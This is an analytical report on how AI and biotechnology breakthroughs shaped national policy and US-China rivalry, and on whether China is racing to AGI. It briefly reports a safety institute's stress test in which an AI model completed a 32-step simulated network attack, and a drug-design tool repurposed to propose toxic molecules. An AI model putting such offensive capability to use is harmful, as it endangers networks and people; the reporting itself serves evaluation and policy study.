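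The plan's translators disagreed about its motive. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers describes it as a product of China's planning tradition, aimed mainly at domestic problems such as healthcare costs and city transport, and compares it to a list for Santa. In the same brief, Kania sees technological innovation as central to how Chinese leaders understand international competition. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster point to the science ministry, which had been losing influence and tied AI to almost every programme it ran. Ding found signs of the same struggle. The May 2016 plan had divided responsibility for AI among four agencies, while the 2017 plan proposed an office under the science ministry and left out the other three. Rivalry between ministries accounts for details of the plan that neither AlphaGo nor competition with the United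 States can explain.

### South Korea's reaction

A South Korean player had lost to AlphaGo first, and the country's government reacted within days. President Park Geun-hye announced about $860 million for AI by 2020 and said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late, according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that the government had paid AI little attention before the match. Of the three cases, this one gives the clearest support for the breakthrough explanation, because the president named the result, the money followed at once, and South Korea, an American ally, had no reason to fear a company owned by Google.

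Even so, the research institute that was to receive part of the money was reportedly already being planned before Lee played, and the match sped it up. In the United States, where AlphaGo's owner was based, the match caused no comparable alarm. American experts became alarmed sixteen months later, when China published its plan, and Axios reported that Washington responded mostly with worry while the Trump administration tried to cut science spending.

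### How a shock can set a date

South Korea's institute shows that an event can strongly affect when a policy is adopted but have very little effect on whether it is. Officials often have proposals ready long before they can get them approved. A shock gets decision-makers to listen, and the proposal that passes is the one officials had already prepared.

Suppose a plan needs the support of 100 officials, has 80, and gains 10 more each year. It will pass in two years. If a shock wins over 20 officials at once, the plan passes immediately, two years early. But if support had been stuck at 80 for a decade, the plan would never have passed without the shock. Someone who sees only the shock and the announcement can't distinguish these cases. They would need to know whether support was already growing, which is why the earlier Chinese programmes matter so much.

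Support for AI was rising in China. AI entered the Internet+ plan in 2015, got its own three-year plan in 2016 and had an expert committee by September of that year. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol most likely led China to adopt a national AI strategy sooner, and probably raised it from a plan run by ministries to one issued by the State Council. Without AlphaGo, China would probably still have had a national AI plan before 2020, though perhaps with less ambitious targets.

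None of this shows that the plan sped up AI research. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had invested heavily in AI well before the plan appeared, and New America describes the government as following a trend that private companies had started. When officials named a "national team" of four companies in November 2017, they gave each a task it was already working on, such as self-driving cars for Baidu. Similar campaigns for the internet of things in 2008 and big data in 2013 appeared to have petered out.

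### The chip controls came before ChatGPT

ChatGPT can't have caused the US controls on chip sales to China, because the controls came first. Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that Washington was restricting exports of its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, and the Commerce Department announced its controls on 7 October. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, almost eight weeks later. The order is easy to get wrong because few people outside the industry noticed either the chips or the language models until ChatGPT was famous.

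An earlier breakthrough, OpenAI's GPT-3, might have prompted the October rule. Its main lesson, in 2020, was that a language model became much more capable when its developers trained it with far more compute. An official who understood this would have seen advanced chips as the technology to withhold. The rule's design gives this idea some support, because it singled out chips that could both calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips. Developers need both abilities to train a large model on thousands of chips at once.

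Nuclear weapons designers also need advanced chips, for simulations on supercomputers, and that use was closer to the concerns the Commerce Department raised at the time. In its announcement, the department cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. In a speech that September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said of advanced chips in general that America could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of a rival and must keep as large a lead as possible.

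The policy of denying China chip technology is also older than GPT-3. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had been pressing the Dutch government since 2018 to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced chip-printing machine. During Trump's first term, Washington also cut off American supplies to the telecoms firm ZTE and the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua. Large language models later added a new argument for the policy. GPT-3 probably influenced some of the officials who wrote the 2022 rule, a few of whom had worked on AI policy for years, but little evidence suggests that they would have left China's access to the best chips alone without it.

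ChatGPT could have influenced the October 2023 revision of US chip export controls, but that revision mainly closed a gap that had let Nvidia sell China slightly slower versions of its chips. The Commerce Department would have had reason to close that gap even without ChatGPT.

The controls themselves shocked Chinese companies. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?* argues that America set off "China's Sputnik decade" by showing that it could cripple Chinese firms at will. He says Beijing had wanted technological self-sufficiency since the founding of the People's Republic, but now the companies wanted it too. If he is right, China's closest equivalent to Sputnik was an American government decision, which fits the state-rivalry explanation much better than a Go match does.

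### China after ChatGPT

Chinese researchers were building large language models before ChatGPT. In April 2021 Huawei and its partners presented a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Two months later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced one with 1.75 trillion, though its design uses only part of the network at a time. Baidu had been developing its ERNIE models since 2019. These projects followed GPT-3 or earlier American work and drew little public attention.

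ChatGPT was never officially available in China, but it made Chinese companies hurry to build rivals. Baidu confirmed in February 2023 that it was building one, Ernie Bot, and presented it on 16 March. Baidu's shares fell during the demonstration, which was prerecorded. Alibaba presented its own chatbot on 11 April. A co-founder of the delivery company Meituan offered $50 million of his own money to build a Chinese OpenAI, and founders and investors started a series of new laboratories. They were reacting quickly to a specific product, as Google was at the same time, and their reaction can be explained without reference to the government.

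The Chinese government first responded with regulation. On the day Alibaba presented its chatbot, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were truthful and to ensure that their systems' output was true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could promise. The final rules, in force from 15 August 2023, required only effective steps towards accuracy and exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. Companies still had to pass a security assessment before launching a chatbot that might influence public opinion, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone only at the end of August. The state had thus held back China's intended answer to ChatGPT for about five months. This suggests that the government did not think it was in a desperate race, although it may have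 meant to secure its control over public speech first and then go faster.

Much of this regulation was in preparation before ChatGPT as well. The same agency published draft rules on "deep synthesis", its term for generated text, images, sound and video, in January 2022 and issued the final version on 25 November, five days before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT probably prompted the separate rules for chatbots that appeared in the spring of 2023, but Beijing had already decided to regulate generated content.

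The one visible change at the top of the Communist Party came in April 2023, when the Politburo, the party's leading body, called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence" and preventing its risks. China did not issue a new national plan on the scale of its 2017 plan that year, perhaps because the old one was still in effect.

Other governments also reacted to ChatGPT, but few of them started a race. Italy's data-protection authority temporarily blocked it in the spring of 2023. The European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models to an AI law that the European Commission had proposed two years earlier. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce to work on national capability and safety. The response to ChatGPT only partly supports the breakthrough explanation. Governments almost everywhere acted, including several that weren't responding to a rival, but most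 of them chose to supervise AI rather than start programmes to build it faster, and the rush to build came from companies.

### What was new in DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company financed by a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in a long chain of text before answering. OpenAI had not published the method behind its own reasoning model, o1.

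DeepSeek published much of its training method. Its researchers gave V3, a language model released in December, mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Correct answers earned a reward, and training adjusted the model to make rewarded answers more likely. The first experiment, called R1-Zero, used no human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its mistakes. Its text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the researchers started with a small set of worked examples and added further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, compared with 79.2 per cent for o1.

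Anyone could download R1, and using it through DeepSeek cost a fraction of what OpenAI charged. The $5.6 million figure that astonished investors was DeepSeek's estimate for the final training run of V3. It excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. DeepSeek later estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about another $294,000, also for computing alone.

### The alarm in the United States

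Little happened in public for a week after the release. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's Sputnik moment. The next day Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

DeepSeek's V3 model, the source of the $5.6 million figure, had been public for a month when the market fell. Another ChinaFile contributor points out that Sputnik surprised Americans partly because their intelligence services knew little about the Soviet space programme. DeepSeek, by contrast, had published its advances in papers and put its models online, and "hardly anyone in the U.S. paid attention". He calls this an attention failure. The shock came when investors and politicians noticed DeepSeek, so its date is a poor guide to when the technology changed.

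Most of the large American measures from that month were even older than the alarm.

| Measure | Date | What had come before |
|---|---|---|
| Call by a congressional commission for a Manhattan Project for AGI | November 2024 | Made two months before R1 |
| Biden's rule limiting AI chip exports worldwide | 13 January 2025 | Followed two years of narrower controls |
| Stargate, a private plan for $500 billion of data centres | 21 January 2025 | Construction in Texas had begun in 2024 |
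| Trump's order on AI "dominance", which commissioned the AI Action Plan | 23 January 2025 | Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's AI order |
| Texas ban on DeepSeek on state-owned devices | 31 January 2025 | Modelled on earlier bans on TikTok |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | Biden's officials had already considered limits |

R1 was already out when the president announced Stargate at the White House, but $500 billion of construction takes more than a day to plan. The Action Plan of July 2025 is harder to judge because it was written after the alarm over DeepSeek. The January order had required the plan and set its deadline. DeepSeek may have influenced the plan's support for American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though some of Trump's allies had favoured open models before.

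Texas's ban was a direct response to DeepSeek, as were several bills in Congress to keep it off government devices or to cut research ties with China. These measures cost little and built no new capacity. Requiring a licence to export the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia could still sell to China, was a bigger step. R1 strengthened the argument that such chips were helping Chinese developers, but officials were already considering the requirement before R1's release, and the administration reversed it within months.

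A ChinaFile contributor who wrote of "China's Sputnik decade" compares the American response with the one in 1957, when Sputnik led to heavy spending on science and education. Prominent Americans had since declared Sputnik moments over Chinese high-speed rail in 2011, 5G in 2019 and hypersonic missiles in 2021, and he thinks each new declaration made a serious response less likely. When he wrote, several months after R1, the federal government had committed far less money than the alarm implied. Private companies were spending much more, but they had announced huge increases for 2025 either before R1 or within days of it, so they must have planned them before its release.

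Abroad, the first official reactions were mostly about privacy. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app on 30 January, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later. India's response was closer to the American one. Its technology minister said at the end of January that the country would build its own large language model under a national AI programme the cabinet had approved in March 2024.

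When the American company OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model about as capable as R1, in September 2024, no president called it a wake-up call. The political alarm began when a Chinese company matched it. R1 was also much cheaper and free to download, and Nvidia's shares fell mainly because of its low cost. Investors might well have sold just as fast if a small American laboratory had published the same numbers. But the state legislators who banned DeepSeek and the senators who wanted to cut research ties were responding to the fact that it was Chinese. They saw the breakthrough as a national defeat only because they already thought of AI as a contest with China.

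## How breakthroughs in biology and other fields changed ideas of national advantage

Biology is a useful comparison for AI, because scientists there have also produced surprising results that some people described as moves in a contest with China. A breakthrough in either field can change ideas about national power in three ways. Someone can compare it to Sputnik, though the analogy doesn't commit anyone to anything. It can prove useful, as AI did when it solved a problem that biologists had worked on for half a century, which is a reason to spend money. It can also pose a threat, if the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon, and a threat can be a reason either to hurry or to slow down.

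### Gene editing and "Sputnik 2.0"

CRISPR-Cas9 is a gene-editing tool in which a guide molecule finds a matching stretch of DNA and an enzyme cuts it, which can disable a gene. On 28 October 2016 a team at Sichuan University, led by the oncologist Lu You, became the first to put CRISPR-edited cells into a person. The team took immune cells from a patient with advanced lung cancer, disabled the gene for a protein called PD-1, grew more of the cells and injected them back. PD-1 holds back the immune response, and tumours exploit it to protect themselves, so Lu hoped that cells without it would attack the cancer.

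Carl June, an immunotherapy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told the journal Nature that he expected the first test of CRISPR gene editing in a person to trigger "Sputnik 2.0", a biomedical duel between China and the United States. His full remark, in Scientific American's *CRISPR Gene-Editing Tested in a Person for the First Time*, a reprint of Nature's report, shows that he welcomed the duel because he thought competition usually improves the end product. He was the scientific adviser to a planned American trial. A trade journalist went further in Endpoints News' *Sputnik 2.0?* (2016), writing of "a CRISPR-Cas9 gap". The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a Soviet lead that American politicians feared but that did not exist.

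The Chinese trial can't have prompted the American one. Fortune (2016) reported that the American trial had won regulatory clearance earlier that year, with funding from the technology billionaire Sean Parker. Krisch wrote in *First CRISPR Clinical Trial Commences* that American scientists had been planning it for some time. The Chinese lead did not visibly speed up the American trial either. June expected to start in early 2017, but his Pennsylvania team did not treat its first patients until 2019. Lu had obtained approval from a hospital review board, while the Americans had to satisfy federal regulators, who seem to have remained cautious after the trial in Sichuan began.

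Being first was also weak evidence of national ability. Naiyer Rizvi, an oncologist at Columbia University, doubted that edited cells would beat antibodies that already blocked PD-1 and were much easier to make in quantity. American security officials had started worrying about gene editing before the trial. In February 2016, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, listed it among the dangers from weapons of mass destruction.

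### What AlphaFold did

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could read the sequence of a chain cheaply, but finding its shape in a laboratory often took months or years. A computer could not try every possible shape either. *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?*, by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), puts the number for a single protein at 10³⁰⁰.

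AlphaFold, from the laboratory that built AlphaGo, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 2 first collects similar sequences from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it has learned from proteins of known shape, then outputs the position of each atom and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is.

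AlphaFold proved itself in CASP, a contest that biologists have held every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, so no team can look up the answer. One of the main scores is the global distance test:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the team placed within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the correct position, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction that places 70, 90, 98 and 100 per cent of the amino acids within the four distances scores 89.5.

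In a 2018 contest to predict protein structures, the first AlphaFold produced good models for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, which had no known structure to copy from. The next best team managed 14. Two years later AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 across all targets. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was 2.8. DeepMind published the code in July 2021 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put about 350,000 predicted structures online for anyone to use. The collection had grown to more than 200 million a year later.

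AlphaFold proved that AI could do useful science, which AlphaGo had not shown. Its economic value is less certain. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it, but they still have to test whether the molecule is safe and works in people, which takes years however good the software is.

### Who gains from a published result

AlphaFold is hard to assign to one country. DeepMind, which developed it, is in London, but Google has owned the company since 2014. The two DeepMind scientists who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, are British and American respectively. DeepMind trained the system on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that laboratories around the world had filled over decades. The European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts AlphaFold's predictions, belongs to an intergovernmental organisation.

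AlphaFold 2 gave no country an advantage in access, since a laboratory in Shanghai could download it on the same day as one in Boston. The advantage lay in the people, computers and experience that had produced it, which were not part of the release. Google gained most from these, and Britain and the United States gained something through Google. Even this lead was short. DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 but held back the code until November, and then allowed only non-commercial use. Baidu had presented its own version by August, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built another.

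The Nobel committee counted more than two million AlphaFold users in 190 countries by October 2024. This count shows how widely the system spread, but a student who looked up one protein counts as much as a drug company that uses it every day. Comparing national benefits would require data on how often each country's researchers used AlphaFold and what medicines, patents or products resulted.

Drug companies are hard to sort by country too. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, does most of its AI work in Canada and Abu Dhabi and its chemical experiments in China, and its head of clinical development is in Boston, according to a CNBC report on NBC DFW. In June 2025 it claimed the first successful clinical test of a drug discovered by AI, a success that is hard to credit to any one country.

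### The "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in 2022. Its members included Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the earlier commission on AI. NSCEB's April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, predicted "a ChatGPT moment for biotechnology" and warned that America would never catch up if China got there first. It asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years and summed up its strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". About a year earlier, the commissioners had still thought the United States was ahead, but they now saw it falling behind in key areas.

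CNAS (2025) had already used similar language in January, urging policymakers to secure America's place as the global "biopower".

The case for alarm rests on figures like these, which NSCEB collected:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clinical trials launched by Chinese drug companies | 3% (2013) | 28% (2023) |
| Deals in which Chinese firms licensed their discoveries to others | 15 (2019) | 33 (2023) |
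| Chinese share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology | 13% (2010) | 60% (2023) |
| American share of the same papers | 45% (2010) | 7% (2023) |

China's rise in biotechnology began before CRISPR gene editing and AlphaFold. Its leaders announced plans for biotechnology bases in 2007, five years before scientists turned CRISPR into an editing tool, and made the field a "strategic emerging industry" in 2011. Cynthia Tong, who co-wrote a Harvard comparison of national technology, told CNBC that China's flexible regulation lets its companies move faster. Western companies have also helped to pay for the rise. In the months before June 2025, American and European drug companies spent billions on drugs developed in China, and AstraZeneca announced a $2.5 billion research centre in Beijing. Much of this spending looks like ordinary trade, in which both sides expect to gain.

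The commissioners argue that trade creates dependence. They imagine researchers in Shanghai developing a drug that ends cancer as we know it, and Beijing cutting off the supply to America during a crisis over Taiwan. The scenario is fictional, as they admit, but 79 per cent of the American drug companies in a 2024 industry survey relied on Chinese contractors for some of their manufacturing. Late that year, China also cut off exports to America of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips. In biotechnology, controlling supply is therefore a clearer route to national power than making a discovery first, because a government can withhold a factory's output much more easily than a published discovery.

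The claim that America would never catch up is weaker. ChatGPT is a poor example of a permanent lead, since DeepSeek released a competitive reasoning model 26 months after ChatGPT came out. The commissioners also undercut the claim with their own historical example, in which the United States was first to fly, fell behind in military aviation before the First World War, and still built up its airpower in time to benefit enormously from it in the Second.

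In these documents, the idea of a national race spread mostly from AI to biology. June had used Sputnik as a comparison in 2016, but by 2025 people discussing biotechnology were taking their comparisons from AI. Yang Fan, a venture capitalist in China, told CNBC that biotechnology's real "DeepSeek moment" was probably five years away. The commissioners also borrowed policies from AI. They credited the chip controls with slowing China's chip industry and proposed export controls on some biotechnology equipment, but warned that these would have to be narrow because suppliers are scattered around the world.

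The commission's report may also have harmed relations between the two countries. Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff who directs a technology programme at Harvard, told CNBC that they were unlikely to cooperate on anything, and that the report made cooperation on biotechnology and AI in some ways the least likely.

### Measuring which country is ahead

Rosenbach's group tried to replace such impressions with numbers. Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, compared 25 countries in five technologies. They chose 48 "pillars", such as funding, skilled people and computing power, and filled them with more than 3,375 data points. After converting the data to common scales, they multiplied each score by a weight and added the results:

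Total = 0.35 × semiconductors + 0.25 × AI + 0.20 × biotechnology + 0.15 × space + 0.05 × quantum

The group set the weights by rating each technology from one to five on six criteria, including geopolitical importance and time to maturity. It calls the weights provisional and lets users of its website change them.

The United States came first in all five technologies in the index. Rosenbach and colleagues write that Europe's total is roughly half of America's and two-thirds of China's, which puts China at about three-quarters of the American total. They found a considerable American lead in AI, based on money, computing power and algorithms, while China led in data and skilled people. The gap was narrow in biotechnology, where they thought China had its best immediate chance of overtaking the United States. America was stronger in genetic engineering and vaccine research, and China in making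 medicines. In *US, China and Europe*, a newspaper article on the index, Rosenbach and Giannone describe the two countries as in "substantial balance" in biotechnology.

Other researchers get nearly the opposite result by counting scientific papers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranked China first in high-quality research on 66 of 74 technologies, including synthetic biology, according to *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025). MoneyWeek's *China takes the lead in the global AI tech race* reports that the institute had the United States ahead in 60 of 64 technologies two decades earlier. In AI alone, China produced 30 per cent of the top publications and the United States 18 per cent, according to ITIF's *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025).

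These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *US still ahead of China in tech race* explains that Harvard's group gave heavy weight to public and private funding, an American strength that counts of papers leave out. For example, if one country scored 90 for funding and 60 for papers, and its rival scored 60 and 90, the first country would win by 78 to 72 with funding weighted at 60 per cent and papers at 40. It would lose by the same margin if the weights were swapped.

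Politicians can cite Harvard's index to claim that America is winning, or the Australian index to argue for a bigger budget. Neither index is a good guide to what happened after a particular breakthrough. Most of Harvard's data were from 2023, before DeepSeek released R1, and a single edition can't show whether a country's progress sped up.

### When biology becomes a threat

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules instead of rejecting them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of these molecules, and producing and delivering a chemical weapon takes much more than a design. Still, they had shown that a tool built for medicine could be used to design toxic molecules with few changes.

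Biological threats led directly to government supervision of AI in the United States. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, he set the limit a thousand times lower, at 10²³, which would have covered a biological model trained with as much computing as GPT-3. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

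The same fear can become an argument for moving faster when the danger comes from a rival state. NSCEB warns of untraceable pathogens and of Chinese soldiers with edited genes, and argues that mastering biotechnology is the best defence. Some of its evidence about Chinese intentions is weak. It cites the Chinese scientist who produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 as a sign of where the country may be heading, but a Chinese court sent him to prison. China has also restricted exports of gene-editing technology for human use since December 2023, according to *Synthetic Biology* by SCSP, a think tank that Schmidt founded. The restrictions could reflect caution about the technology or a wish to keep it from competitors.

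Defence against engineered diseases creates a security dilemma, because much of the knowledge needed to stop a pathogen would also help someone design one, and outsiders can't easily tell defensive research from weapons research. Biberman (2024) concludes in *US-China Rivalry in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that China is too advanced to isolate and that the two governments need sustained diplomacy. Even the commission wanted America to work with China, where prudent, on biological safety standards.

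### State programmes for AI in science

On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that America was in a race for global technology dominance and compared the effort needed to the Manhattan Project. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that other officials compared the mission to the Apollo programme and that the Energy Department aimed to double the productivity of American research.

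The order's practical measures are more modest than the comparison. Trump told the Energy Department to connect federal supercomputers, cloud services, laboratories and scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use it to train foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks) for particular sciences, and to build AI agents that could test hypotheses and run parts of an experiment. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the programme, in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and critical materials. It had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one.

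The order contained no money and made the work depend on funding from Congress. It also followed from existing policy. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (Hendrix, 2025) points out that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called scientific data a "national strategic asset". In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, so the national laboratories could use models that companies were already building.

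China had started earlier. Weinan E, a mathematician at Peking University, had promoted "AI for science" there since 2018, the year of AlphaFold's first victory. In March 2023 the science ministry and the country's main fund for basic research announced a programme under that name, whose priorities included drug development, genetics, crop breeding and new materials. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. Science and technology came first among its six areas, and the plan called for large scientific models, shared data and more automated research facilities.

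The similarity between the two governments' programmes doesn't prove that either was responding to the other. Both had large public laboratories, scattered data and AlphaFold as a working example, which would be enough to suggest such a programme even without a rival. Trump's order mentions neither AlphaFold nor the Chinese plans. A budget paper or memo in which an official asked for a larger platform because of what China was building would be better evidence of a response than Trump's talk of a race.

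### Hacking and mathematics in 2026

Hacking produced a much faster political reaction than biology had. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated attack against a company's network. The attack had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the model completed all of them in three of ten attempts. The result made a previously theoretical danger concrete, although the simulation had no human defenders, so it didn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

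Within weeks the White House had drafted the testing order that Trump postponed in May. The government's separate order to Anthropic, on foreigners' access, treats a model as a national asset, which is possible because a company can restrict a model that it runs on its own computers. Nobody could have treated AlphaFold 2 that way after its release, because a company can't take back a model that millions of people have downloaded.

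The officials who worried about hacking wanted to limit AI models that can hack, but also to use them for defence. A bank or a power company would like to find the flaws in its software before an attacker does, and a government that fears a rival's hacking model has reason to want a better one at home. So the threat can be a reason for both faster development and closer supervision, as the argument over Trump's order showed.

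Mathematical results, by contrast, are usually harmless and public. In January 2026 users of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 obtained a proof for an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a computer then checked the proof line by line. Once someone publishes a proof, mathematicians in every country can use it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme to speed up pure mathematics with AI in April 2025, so the proofs of 2026 can't have prompted it. A government would have more reason for secrecy if an AI system found a quick way to break common encryption, because the government could read a rival's messages until the rival found out.

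### Did any of this speed up frontier AI?

The main policy documents ask for different things, and their connection to general-purpose AI varies.

| Document | Main request | Connection to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| NSCEB, April 2025 | $15 billion for biotechnology, shared biological data, limits on Chinese suppliers | AI as a tool for biologists |
| Burnham and Yang, April 2025 | Blocking China's progress in biotechnology and investing at home | Data centres and power stations on federal land |
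| China's AI+ plan, August 2025 | AI throughout the economy, including science | Scientific models, with better general models and computing as support |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | A shared platform for AI in science | Large-scale training, chiefly of scientific models |

The biotechnology commission's leading proposals include a coordinating office in the White House, an investment fund, simpler regulation and new centres at the national laboratories. It says that biologists lack computing power, among other things. But its proposed $15 billion over five years is small compared with AI investment. Stargate's private backers alone planned to spend $500 billion on data centres.

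A brief by Burnham and Yang (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, links biotechnology to AI more directly. As one way to win the contest in biotechnology, it proposed letting companies build data centres and power stations on federal land. If the government had adopted that idea for the sake of biology, biology would have been a reason to build the infrastructure of frontier AI. But Biden had already ordered agencies to offer federal sites for AI data centres in January 2025, three months before the brief appeared.

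AlphaFold 2's size is also a reason to doubt a large effect. It had about 93 million parameters, and GPT-3 was nearly 1,900 times its size. Its success was at least as much an argument for good data and clever design as for enormous models. Biologists have since built larger models, and NSCEB cites one with more than 100 billion parameters from BioMap, a company founded by Baidu's chief executive. Even so, a government could fund much useful AI for biology without paying for a frontier model.

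The Genesis Mission is the most likely exception, because Trump wanted it to accelerate AI development as well as science. Showing that it did would require evidence that companies or laboratories built computing capacity they would not otherwise have built, or trained a general model sooner, because of it. Shared access to existing supercomputers and commercial models wouldn't count. The same test applies to China, where funding for AI in science may pay for chips and engineers that later contribute to general models, or may divert them from that work.

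Biology may influence frontier AI more inside the companies that build it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and Hassabis went from predicting protein structures to running Google's main AI research. People who believe that general AI will cure diseases have a reason to build it quickly even if no other country is trying. They also work for companies that sell the models, so it is hard to tell how much the hope of cures speeds up their work.

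## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Most people who describe AI development as a race to AGI are American, but it is only a race if China is racing too. Several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI, while the government mostly does not say this, so it helps to consider them separately. The government is racing only if it is speeding up its work on AGI for fear that the United States will get there first.

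### The government's plans

Under the State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025, adoption of AI agents and smart devices should pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and AI should run through the whole economy and society by 2035. Transformer notes that the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with an ageing population. Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026), a release from a state magazine, gives stroke screening, smart factories and smart pharmacies as examples of the initiative at work. A government with a secret AGI programme would publish the same examples. The targets are better evidence of the government's priorities, because ministries and local officials organise their work around them.

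In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach. That seems right, since planners who want something built usually set a quantity and a date. Still, a ministry or city can cite the phrase when it wants money for AGI research.

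The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also hard to translate. It can mean "artificial general intelligence", but a more direct translation is "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is European law's name for a class of models that already exist. Transformer considers the Chinese term less loaded than the English one. But Chinese officials have heard the stronger meaning too. In a 2018 lecture to the standing committee of China's legislature, Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, contrasted specialised AI such as AlphaGo with general AI, which he compared to the human brain and said was still in its starting phase. He called human-level machine intelligence the field's ultimate goal and warned against setting unrealistic targets. When the Politburo used the same term in April 2023, it could have meant better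 chatbots or a machine equal to a person, but translating the term as "AGI" hides this ambiguity from English readers.

### Money and computing power

The AI+ Initiative has no total budget. Ministries, local governments, state banks and companies all pay for parts of it, so no single document shows how much China spends on AGI. Some announced sums give an idea of the scale.

| Who | Sum | Date |
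|---|---|---|
| Chinese state investors, for a national AI fund | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | January 2025 |
| Bank of China, in loans and other finance for the AI industry over five years | 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) | January 2025 |
| Alibaba, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) | February 2025 |
| Zhipu, everything raised from investors, including its stock-market listing | About $2 billion | By May 2026 |
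| Microsoft, for AI data centres in one financial year | About $80 billion | January 2025 |
| Microsoft, invested in OpenAI | $13 billion | By May 2026 |

Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft planned to spend in a single year. Transformer's comparison of Zhipu's funding with Microsoft's stake in OpenAI understates the gap, because it counts everything Zhipu has raised but only one investor's contribution to OpenAI. The Bank of China's trillion is harder to compare, because it is mostly credit for a whole supply chain, and some of that lending, such as a loan to a robot factory, does little for AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing too, but on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

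Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which Transformer calls a necessary condition for a serious state-led effort to build AGI. Centralisation may not be strictly necessary, because the United States leads without having pooled its compute. But American companies can each afford an enormous cluster of chips, while China has around a tenth of the world's AI compute, by Kahl's figures, spread over many firms. In the AI+ Initiative, the State Council did ask for very large clusters and a national network linking data centres. Such a network helps a hospital or a car maker rent spare capacity, but falls far short of giving one laboratory the use of the country's best chips.

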